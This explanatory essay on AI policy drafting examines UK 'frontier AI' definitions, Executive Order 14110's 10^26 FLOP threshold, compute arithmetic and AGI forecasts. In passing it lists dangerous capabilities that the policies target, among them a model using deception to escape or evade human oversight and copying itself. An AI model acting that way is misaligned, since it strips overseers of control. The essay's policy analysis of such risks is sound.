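# Why AI policy speaks of "frontier AI" and computing thresholds instead of AGI and its arrival date

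## What it means to write AI policy without naming AGI or a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. No agreed test for it exists. Forecasts of when AI will reach AGI or some other stated level of capability, called timelines, range from a year or two to several decades. Governments have nonetheless been writing rules for advanced AI since 2023, and most of those rules mention neither AGI nor a date for it. They apply to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (each legal text draws the line differently), to "dual-use foundation models", or to models whose training took more than a stated amount of computation. That computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

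AGI does come up in the background papers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes it as an uncertain variable that could affect both the benefits and the drawbacks of AI. The report notes that experts disagree about how to define and measure AGI, whether anyone can build it, when, and how long it would then take to spread. When the report considers which companies a rule should cover, it discusses thresholds, which it calls "often imperfect but necessary tools".

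### One duty, three wordings

Suppose that a legislature in 2026 wants developers to send the government the results of their safety tests before they release a powerful model. The drafters have to specify which models. They might write "any artificial general intelligence". They might write "any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP". Or they might write "any model at least as capable as today's best", where "today" means the day of release, so that the bar rises as models improve. (If "today" meant the day the law passed, the bar would stay at the level of 2026, and before long nearly every new model would clear it.)

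| Wording | AGI arrives in 2028 | AGI arrives in 2050 | AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI" | Nobody reports until 2028; then a dispute begins over whether the model qualifies | Nobody reports for 24 years | Nobody ever reports |
| "More than 10^26 FLOP" | Developers of the largest models report from the start; the AGI's developer does so only if its training run was that large | The largest developers report at first, and perhaps a crowd of small ones later, as computation gets cheaper | As for 2050 |
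| "At least as capable as today's best" | The leading developers report from the start, including whoever builds the AGI | Each year's leaders report | Each year's leaders report, even if progress stalls and their models hold no surprises |

A reporting rule that names AGI works badly in every scenario, including the one where AGI comes soon. A developer that doesn't want to report can deny that its model is AGI, and a court would have no accepted test to show otherwise. A model well short of AGI could also help someone attack a power grid, and its developer would not have to report it.

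The compute wording and the relative wording have some effect in all three futures because neither depends on AGI. This is capability-agnostic drafting, meaning wording whose legal effect does not depend on AI reaching a named general level, or on a date for reaching it. It is roughly a hedge in the investor's sense, since the legislature accepts a looser fit to each possible future in return for a rule that has some effect in all of them. The hedge covers only the rule's trigger. A duty to submit test results may be sensible for a 2026 model but far too weak for AGI, and no change of trigger can fix that.

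### Proxies, and the cases they miss

Legislators count floating-point operations, which are harmless in themselves, because the number is a measurable proxy for the risk they want to regulate. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that this involves two proxies, since computation stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. The paper warns that definitions based on a proxy for a proxy tend to stop matching their purpose.

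Drafters accept two layers of proxies mostly because of what people can measure, and when. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty or a legal presumption applies. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computation a model will need, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. A capability threshold, a level of measured performance (usually at a dangerous task) above which a duty applies, removes one of the proxies. But a developer generally cannot measure a capability until the model exists, and good tests of general-purpose models are hard to build. Risk is harder still to measure. So the closer a threshold gets to risk itself, the less certain the drafter can be about who has to comply.

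Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches cases it was not meant to catch, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it was meant to catch. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, illustrates both errors with the stock example "no vehicles in the park". If the rule's purpose is quiet, it is over-inclusive when it keeps out a silent vehicle and under-inclusive when a noisy aircraft passes overhead. Rule-makers often accept both errors on purpose, because a plain rule is easier to obey and enforce than "make no noise that disturbs others". New technology then upsets this trade-off. Bennett Moses imagines bubble cars that bounce harmlessly off whatever they hit, which the rule would ban, and loud hover cars that fly above the park, which it might not cover.

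A threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses dangerous models trained with less compute and covers harmless ones trained with more. A relative definition compares a model with the best existing models, so its scope changes as they improve. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen falls outside the definition once stronger models appear, even though the pathogen would be just as deadly.

*Legal Considerations* describes another kind of moving boundary, which depends on how well regulators understand a model. The precedent is the American Toxic Substances Control Act, under which any chemical missing from a government list counts as new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. A similar rule for AI would remove models from the "frontier" category as regulators became familiar with them. That would address the last cell of the table, where leading developers keep filing reports about models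 that regulators already understand. But somebody would have to decide when a model has become familiar.

A proxy can also work well at first and become less useful over time. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and related ideas, calls this "governance misspecification". Its example is the 1990s export control on "high-performance computers", whose threshold began at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that the United States had to raise the threshold six times within a decade. Eventually, according to *Legal Considerations*, the unit itself stopped being a useful measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

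The usual remedy is delegated updating, which lets an agency or commission change a definition without a new statute. The computer case suggests that being able to change the number may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend that officials be able to replace the metric for AI as well as adjust its value.

### How this differs from technology neutrality

Long before frontier models existed, lawyers tried to write durable rules for technology by referring to effects or functions, a practice called technology-neutral drafting. A technology-neutral statute might use "signature" where a narrower one would use "ink on paper". Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, gave the principle qualified support in information and communications law. He concluded that legislation should abstract from particular technologies to the extent that it lasts and people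 can still know where they stand under it. These two aims conflict, so he proposed managing them with several levels of legislation, open-ended formulations, and periodic review of a mixture of abstract and concrete rules. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that advocates used the principle in different senses and questioned whether it achieved what legislators wanted.

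Bennett Moses separates two of those senses. A law may be neutral in that it does not favour one existing technology over another or, more ambitiously, in that it keeps working as technology changes. She thinks careful drafting can often make a law fair between known technologies, but cannot by itself make it durable.

She uses car brakes as an example. A rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes favours one product. A maximum stopping distance is better because any type of brake may meet it, but it disadvantages a future car that protects people by some means other than stopping. A rule against harmful collisions is more general still. The most general rule, "All must act so as to preserve human life", would never become obsolete, but manufacturers could not use it. She advises drafting laws at the highest level of generality that still works and leaving the detail to agencies, which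 can revise it faster. The AI equivalent of the most general rule would be "no developer may release a dangerous model".

Other scholars are more hostile. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* calls the principle "often self-defeating", citing American copyright law, which has needed many revisions despite four decades of technology-neutral default rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects future-proofing altogether. It argues that fear of new technologies leads to bespoke, brittle statutes that entrench incumbents, and that the general tools of the common law would work better. If that is right, all three wordings of the reporting duty are mistakes, whatever trigger they use.

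Technology-neutral drafting allows for uncertainty about which technology people will use, while capability-agnostic drafting allows for uncertainty about how far one technology will get, and when. A statute can have either property without the other. A duty on "AGI" is technology-neutral because it would apply to a machine of any design, but it depends entirely on a level of capability. The 10^26 threshold applies regardless of what the finished model can do, but it depends on capability coming from very large training runs. If developers found another route to capable models, the threshold would fail for the reasons Bennett Moses gives, whether or not AGI had arrived. Avoiding the word "AGI" therefore protects a law against bad forecasts but not against a change in method.

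The label "capability-agnostic" is also imprecise. Several official texts list particular dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons, so they are hardly agnostic about capability. They do leave open the general level of AI and the date. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the phrase differently, in passing, for terms like "trustworthy AI" that could apply to a system of any strength. The label is useful here in a narrow sense, in which a text can name any number of specific dangers and still count, provided that none of its duties depends on the arrival of AGI or of a particular year.

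### The forecasts behind the hedge

The years 2028 and 2050 in the example are not arbitrary. Serious forecasters gave both in 2026, though not for the same event.

The later year comes from a panel of experts, whose answers from April and May appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists estimated when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed, rather than when it would exist, on condition that this agreement came before 2100. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Given the condition,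 the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, gave 2047. Without the condition, the year by which the experts' estimate reaches 50% falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, because 50% is 62.5% of their 80%. This calculation treats the medians as a single person's view.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a much earlier date. In July 2026, its list of questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds the site's definition of AGI both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so meeting it could be harder than doing remote office work. But it doesn't require work over long periods or new scientific insight, so a system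 might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The review adds that the forecasters seem to be people unusually interested in AI.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an even narrower event. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports that the group's April update concerns an "automated coder", a system that could take over the coding at an AI company from its human staff, and that Daniel Kokotajlo of the group expects one in 2028. An automated coder might arrive decades before the panel's AGI without either forecast being wrong. Lee mainly criticizes the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, so nobody will know how to judge the prediction when the year is over. A statute that used "AGI" without defining it would have the same defect, and people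 could be penalized under it.

The strongest evidence that definitions matter comes from a single group of respondents. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, reports on a survey in which the research group AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 AI researchers, collected in December 2024. The even-odds date was 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for all occupations being open to automation. The survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Only about one researcher in ten responded, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, so neither year deserves much weight by itself. The gap deserves more, because it comes from the phrasing of the question.

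Individual forecasts move quickly, too. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, and two to three years away in the autumn of 2026. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Hassabis defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, and would test for it by training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it derived general relativity. The test is attractive, but it is hard to imagine in a regulation.

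If a legislature had copied Hassabis's December estimate into a bill, the estimate would have been out of date within a year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little, especially superforecasters and the general public, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, and it covers AI progress in general rather than AGI, but it is a reason to check hedged wording against early dates at least as carefully as against late ones.

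### Counting the computation

A compute threshold replaces all of this with arithmetic. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation of the training computation C is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the chips perform about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4.

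Meta, for example, reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in the American order of 2023, so the model was presumptively a special case under the EU's rules but not under the American order. To reach the American threshold, Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens.

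The formula also shows that compute is a loose proxy for capability. A model with ten times the parameters and a tenth of the tokens would have the same C, but would probably be worse because it was trained on too little text for its size. The formula also leaves out the quality of the data and the skill of the engineers, and as training methods improve, the same C produces a more capable model.

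Official texts that avoid AGI have made very different choices within these limits. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. What triggers the duty: an amount of computation, a measured ability, a comparison with other models, or an official's decision?
2. Who can change the trigger, and can they replace the metric or only the number?
3. What happens if capability jumps, so that a far stronger model appears within months, or comes out of a training run below the line?
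4. Does the text commit to a date, either for AI reaching some level or for the review or expiry of its own rules?

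## The United Kingdom and the term "frontier AI"

In 2023 the British government organised a taskforce, a summit and an international declaration around the phrase "frontier AI", which was new to policy that year. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper whose 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They used the term for very powerful foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks.) The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, and using deception to escape human control.

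Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because they wanted developers to assess a model before anyone knew what it could do. A definition that required proof of danger would have applied too late. They did not think any model then in use had capabilities of this kind, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might, which put their frontier roughly one generation ahead of the models then available.

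Anderljung and colleagues left narrow systems out of their definition of "frontier AI", even dangerous ones. Other researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such a system better. They also avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was using it in its AI Act for a wider class of models.

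The authors admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation, because an official would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules applied to it. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by comparison, for example as any model trained with more computation than those already deployed. The paper quotes a slightly earlier comparative definition from Shevlane and colleagues' *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). That definition covered models close to or above the average capability of the best existing ones, provided that they also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities.

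In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues considered how a regulator might do better, though no option fully satisfied them. One option was a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that falls over time, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Another was to regulate only models likely to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe. This rule would cover fewer models as regulators learned more, but they would have to predict whether a new model would outperform an old one, and even a smaller model might do so if it used a better algorithm.

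### From a taskforce to a declaration

The government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in spring 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The new name shifted the emphasis from how models are built to the most advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

In October the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the coming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. "For the purposes of the Summit", it defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition dropped danger, the core of the July definition, and brought back "general-purpose", a term that Anderljung and colleagues had avoided. According to a notice at the front, the paper was not government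 policy.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit in November. It defines frontier AI in nearly the same words as the discussion paper, but adds narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The discussion paper had left out narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* explains the addition by saying that officials thought the harms they had in mind were most likely at the frontier, but expected a few to come from very specific narrow systems.

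The Declaration mentions neither AGI nor a date for its arrival. That probably made agreement easier, since governments with very different expectations about AGI can all accept that some models are ahead of others. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan et al., 2026) reports that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the 2024 Seoul summit, repeated the Declaration's wording and extended it from models to "models or systems".

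### What "match or exceed" covers

Because the British definition includes models that "match" the most advanced ones, it always covers the current leader and any rival that catches up. The category can therefore never be empty, and the definition never expires. Without the word "match", the definition would cover only models better than everything in existence, which would exclude the current leader. The July definition, by contrast, covers nothing if no model could be dangerous.

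It is unclear whether "today's" means the day of publication or the day someone applies the definition. In October 2023, the discussion paper's examples were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, used the second meaning in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), where frontier AI in 2030 means the most capable and general models available that year.

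The same paper also uses the term inconsistently. It lists abilities that future systems would need in order to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", among them better memory, planning and some capacity for self-improvement. But the definition compares models with one another, so the best models of 2023 already met it. The list briefly treats frontier AI as a standard that no model had reached. A few pages later, the paper notes that most definitions of AGI would require the same abilities.

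Nobody could enforce the definition as it stands, because it doesn't specify which tests to use, how close a score counts as a match, or who decides. If a regulator accused a company of releasing a frontier model without reporting it, the company could ask which models were the most advanced on that day, and on which tests. If one rival led at programming and another at mathematics, it could ask whether its model had to match both or only one. If its model scored two points below the leader, it could dispute whether that was close enough to "match".

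Anderljung and colleagues also wanted developers to know before training whether a rule would apply to them. If the rule compared models with the best existing ones, a company would have to guess what its competitors would have released by the time it finished training.

A model can also improve after its release. The UK government's discussion paper describes how better prompts, tools and "scaffolds" (software that lets a model plan and carry out a series of steps) can raise capability without much computation. A model could therefore become frontier AI through a customer's changes after its developer had stopped working on it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accepts this consequence and defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed computing threshold. Its boundary depends on the model's tools, permissions and operating environment. This definition is realistic about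 where risk comes from, but it means the same model could count as frontier AI for only some of its customers.

Britain's relative definition has an advantage over a compute threshold because it needs no updating. The discussion paper cites research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the computation needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need 10^26 ÷ 2^3, or about 1.25 × 10^25, in 2026. The threshold would therefore have to fall to an eighth of its original value to keep covering equally capable models.

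The definition works less well when capabilities jump suddenly. If one company pulled far ahead, its model would immediately qualify as frontier AI, however little computation went into it. But every other company's models would stop qualifying at the same time, even though they had become no safer.

### Scenarios in place of a forecast

A loose definition was enough for a conference agenda, but departments planning for 2030 also need some view of what AI will be able to do by then. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for its 2023 paper, and their predictions for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, estimates of the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2040 to 2068.

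The paper gave several reasons to be wary of all these numbers. Many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and independent researchers generally could not inspect the models. The paper also predicted disputes over whether any given system was AGI. Quantitative forecasts often miss factors such as regulation, public acceptance or what several AI systems might do in combination.

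The UK government authors' main argument for setting AGI aside, however, was that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, not from the number of tasks at which it equals a person. A future model that far surpassed people at some tasks but lagged behind at others could be very dangerous, even though few would call it AGI. They therefore concluded that "a focus on the concept of AGI may not be productive".

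This is a strong argument against using AGI as the trigger for a rule, but a weaker one for leaving AGI out of planning, because breadth can itself be a source of risk. A system that could do nearly every cognitive task could also do AI research. The discussion paper, published for the same summit, warned that automated research might bring very capable systems sooner than expected and leave less time to prepare.

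The Government Office for Science gave policymakers five scenarios for 2030 instead of a single forecast, using a method it later described in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The team chose five factors that were both important and uncertain: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. Taking two plausible extremes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative among the remaining 13.

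In one of the five scenarios, "Unpredictable advanced AI", volunteers and small developers link open-source systems together in the late 2020s and produce highly autonomous agents. The big laboratories have kept adding computation, but the breakthrough comes from people who need much less of it. A rule that covered only very large training runs might miss these agents. In another scenario, "AI disrupts the workforce", fairly narrow systems cause unemployment and a public backlash, although their operators consider them technically safe. Neither scenario depends on anyone deciding whether AGI has arrived.

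None of the scenarios is benign, because they were meant to test policies under strain. They were written quickly, to be ready for the summit, and the fuller *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* cautioned that parts of it might soon be out of date. In June 2026 the Office replaced the whole set.

The new scenarios describe three paths for AI capability. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", progress accelerates, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform expert humans "at virtually all cognitive tasks".

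That last path amounts to AGI by 2029. The 2026 paths also compare AI with people, whereas the summit definition compared it with other AI. The government has, in effect, included an early arrival date for AGI in its planning material without endorsing it, and the document carries the usual notice that it is not a statement of policy.

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios. A department can use them to check whether its plans would survive "Take-Off", but not to decide how much money to spend preparing for it. None of the scenarios covers a complete halt in progress. Even the lowest score for capability assumes systems substantially better than those of 2026, so a department that wanted to plan for a halt would have to write its own scenario. The Office does see a danger in slow progress, because institutions might relax and then be caught out by a sudden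 breakthrough.

### Why the international report chose another term

At Bletchley the governments also agreed to support a scientific report on "the capabilities and risks of frontier AI", according to the chair's statement in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). This became the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The report nevertheless used "general-purpose AI" as its main term, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It distinguished this from AGI, which has no universal definition and usually refers to a possible future system, whereas several existing models were already general-purpose.

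Covering all general-purpose AI has a practical advantage for a review of evidence. A model stays general-purpose after better ones appear, so a study of it remains relevant when the model is two years old and thousands of people still use it. A report confined to frontier AI would, if the term were taken literally, have to drop each model as soon as a competitor overtook it. But a law with the wider scope would impose the same duties on many weaker models unless the legislature added a further test.

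### Giving the frontier a width

The British definition uses the best models as its standard but does not specify how far behind them a model may be and still count as frontier AI. Two later definitions set this limit at one year.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts check the safety claims of leading AI companies. It counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it performs "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

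To see what difference the year makes, suppose everyone accepts one test of general ability, and the best score among widely deployed models rises steadily from 40 in January 2026 to 60 in January 2027. That same month, a company releases a model that scores 50.

| Definition | January 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper: matches or exceeds today's best | Outside, because 50 is below 60 | Outside |
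| Frontier Model Forum: outperforms every other model widely deployed for 12 months | Inside, because the best of those scores 40 | Outside, because a model from July 2026 that scores just over 50 has now been out for a year |
| Brundage and colleagues: no more than a year behind the state of the art | Inside, because the best models passed 50 about six months earlier | Outside, because they passed 50 about 13 months earlier |

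Under either of the one-year rules, the model is frontier AI for about six months.

The two rules can still give different results. A new model that only matches a leading model more than a year old fails the Forum's test because it doesn't outperform that model, but it passes the other test because it isn't behind. Secret models make a larger difference, because the Forum considers only widely deployed models, while "the state of the art" might include a much stronger model that a company uses only internally. In that case, the best public model could be more than a year behind, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use as well, which would at least let auditors find out.

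Both one-year rules work better than the British wording when one company moves far ahead of the others. If a model scoring 95 appeared in February 2027, the British definition would immediately cover that model alone. The one-year rules would keep the previous leaders in scope until February 2028, giving regulators a year to decide whether those models still needed watching. A regulator could apply either rule once the tests were chosen, but the legislature that adopted it would have to say who chooses them.

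### Whom the term serves

Helfrich, in *The harms of terminology* (2024), called for people to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" altogether. Ravindran and colleagues report that critics of the term call it hype that directs attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms that AI is already causing. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), on Schneier on Security, criticises the metaphor itself, arguing that talk of new frontiers gave people permission for land grabs and exploitation in American history and could do the same for AI.

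The companies that gain most from the term helped to spread it. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the July 2023 paper, though their being listed does not imply their employers' endorsement, and the same companies put "frontier" in the name of their industry body. The term makes their products sound pioneering. If it also persuades governments that the serious dangers lie in the next model, the companies face less pressure over the current one. In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulators who depend on company expertise may come to favour the industry, and that licences could concentrate power in the firms that hold them.

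One point in the term's defence is that those authors proposed to put burdens on exactly these companies. They judged self-regulation insufficient and discussed registration, enforcement powers and licensing, with an exemption below a computing threshold to spare small and academic developers. The British government also discussed present harms while using the term. Its paper for the summit has sections on bias, lost jobs and false information, as well as on misuse and loss of control. A narrow term becomes a problem when people treat it as the whole subject. Even *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, which recommends "frontier AI" for work on the newest models, advises against confining governance to them.

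The defence depends on the duties that follow, though, and in Britain none have followed. In the King's Speech of July 2024, a newly elected government said it would seek to legislate for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", another relative phrase with no test for which models qualify. By October 2026 Parliament had passed no such law, and no developer in Britain had a statutory duty that depended on its model counting as frontier AI.

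## The United States, 2023 to 2025: "dual-use foundation models" and the 10^26 threshold

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which led to a reporting duty for developers, something Britain still lacks. The order covered many subjects, from fraud to discrimination in hiring, but did not mention AGI or when it might arrive. It used two definitions for the most powerful models, one based on danger and the other on a computing threshold.

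The danger-based definition describes a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (without people labelling the data first). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

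- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks on many kinds of target by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The list of dangers begins with "such as", so other serious dangers count too. A model with safeguards still meets the definition, even if they stop ordinary users from reaching the dangerous abilities. The definition doesn't compare models with one another, so a dangerous model still meets it after better ones appear.

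The definition is hard to use as a trigger for reporting, however, because nobody can be sure before training whether a model will meet it. Anderljung and colleagues had admitted the same weakness in their own definition. After training, a company could dispute how serious a risk is or how easy a modification would be. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly.

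Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These thresholds counted operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid them by switching number formats.

*Legal Considerations* calls the danger-based definition "quasi-statutory" because it serves the purpose a definition in a statute usually serves, while an agency supplies the detail. At first, though, only the 10^26 threshold determined which models had to be reported. Three hypothetical models show how much the two definitions could differ.

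| Model | Danger-based definition | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with 100 billion parameters and 5 × 10^25 operations that can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Inside | Outside |
| Weather model with 50 billion parameters and 2 × 10^26 operations | Outside, because it does nothing dangerous | Inside |
| DNA model with 5 billion parameters and 2 × 10^23 operations that can design a more infectious virus | Outside, because it is too small and too narrow | Inside |

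### Aiming above the known models

The order doesn't explain the choice of 10^26, but no model known at the time had reached it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B, released nine months after the order, used about 3.8 × 10^25. In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters.

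The reporting rule covered almost nothing on its first day, but it was meant to cover models still in training, which only their developers could examine. Researchers and customers could already examine the models in use. Any company "demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

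Until official guidance existed, those results had to cover any tests the company had run of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The government didn't have to predict how a model would do. The Biden administration came closest to a forecast when it told the Department of Energy to build testing tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do.

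The threshold does depend on a different prediction, that developers would keep increasing the size of their training runs. Without that growth, the government might have received no reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer that used 3.8 × 10^25 operations in July 2024 would reach 10^26 about eight months later.

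The order also required reports on computing clusters that might train such models. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. At full capacity, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Training runs use well under full capacity, and at 40% the same number of operations would take about 29 days.

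### What companies had to report, and for how long

Commerce sent its first mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. A rule it proposed in September would have made reporting permanent. Every quarter, a company would have to notify the department if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce estimated that reporting would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year.

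The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can supply the national defence. Much of the Federal Register notice is therefore about whether arms makers could rely on AI models.

The proposal would have required developers to notify the department of "any AI model training run" above the threshold, even one for a weather model. The danger-based definition would have mattered only at the next stage, when the department asked its questions. Biological models were to have a separate survey.

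Commerce kept the 10^26 threshold but had already changed the test for computing clusters. It raised the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The order had given it wide freedom to make such changes, since "technical conditions" could mean a different metric as well as a different number.

It is less clear whether an update should have raised or lowered the threshold. The notice expected more companies to pass it as AI advanced, and added that updates might limit how many did, which would mean raising it. But a rule aimed at dangerous abilities needs a falling threshold, because better algorithms achieve the same abilities with less computation. At the rate in the British discussion paper, the threshold would fall to about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. To keep covering only the largest models,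 it would instead have to double every six months, reaching 10^26 × 2^6 = 6.4 × 10^27 in the same period, 512 times the lower figure. The order asked for regular updates without settling whether the threshold should track the largest models or dangerous abilities.

Commerce never had to choose, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the department's instruction to collect reports and its duty to keep the conditions up to date. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposed rule as never finalised. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could order reports again.

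No model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times that amount. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, probably passed the threshold too, although OpenAI published no figure. Since the duty applied during training, the order probably covered some of the work on both models, even though it was no longer in force when they were released. In June 2024, while the order was still in force, the company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times the order's threshold for biological models.

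Ansari argues that the order at least showed a government could run a reporting system based on computation. He adds that nobody has tested how accurate such reports are when a company wants to hide something, and that neither the United States nor the EU had an independent technical way to check the figures.

### Waiting for evidence on open models

The order also called for advice on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, delivered this advice in a July 2024 report.

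NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be justified. The agency focused on marginal risk, the danger that published weights add to what already exists. It advised the government to monitor the field and keep the option of restricting some future models. It argued that a ban in 2024 would have cut off much of the research that could show whether a ban was needed.

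This is a hedge in the policy itself. The 10^26 threshold left open what future models would be able to do, but the duty to report took effect at once. NTIA left open whether the government should act at all, and proposed a procedure for deciding:

1. Collect evidence on each specific risk, including unlikely ones, and choose early indicators for it.
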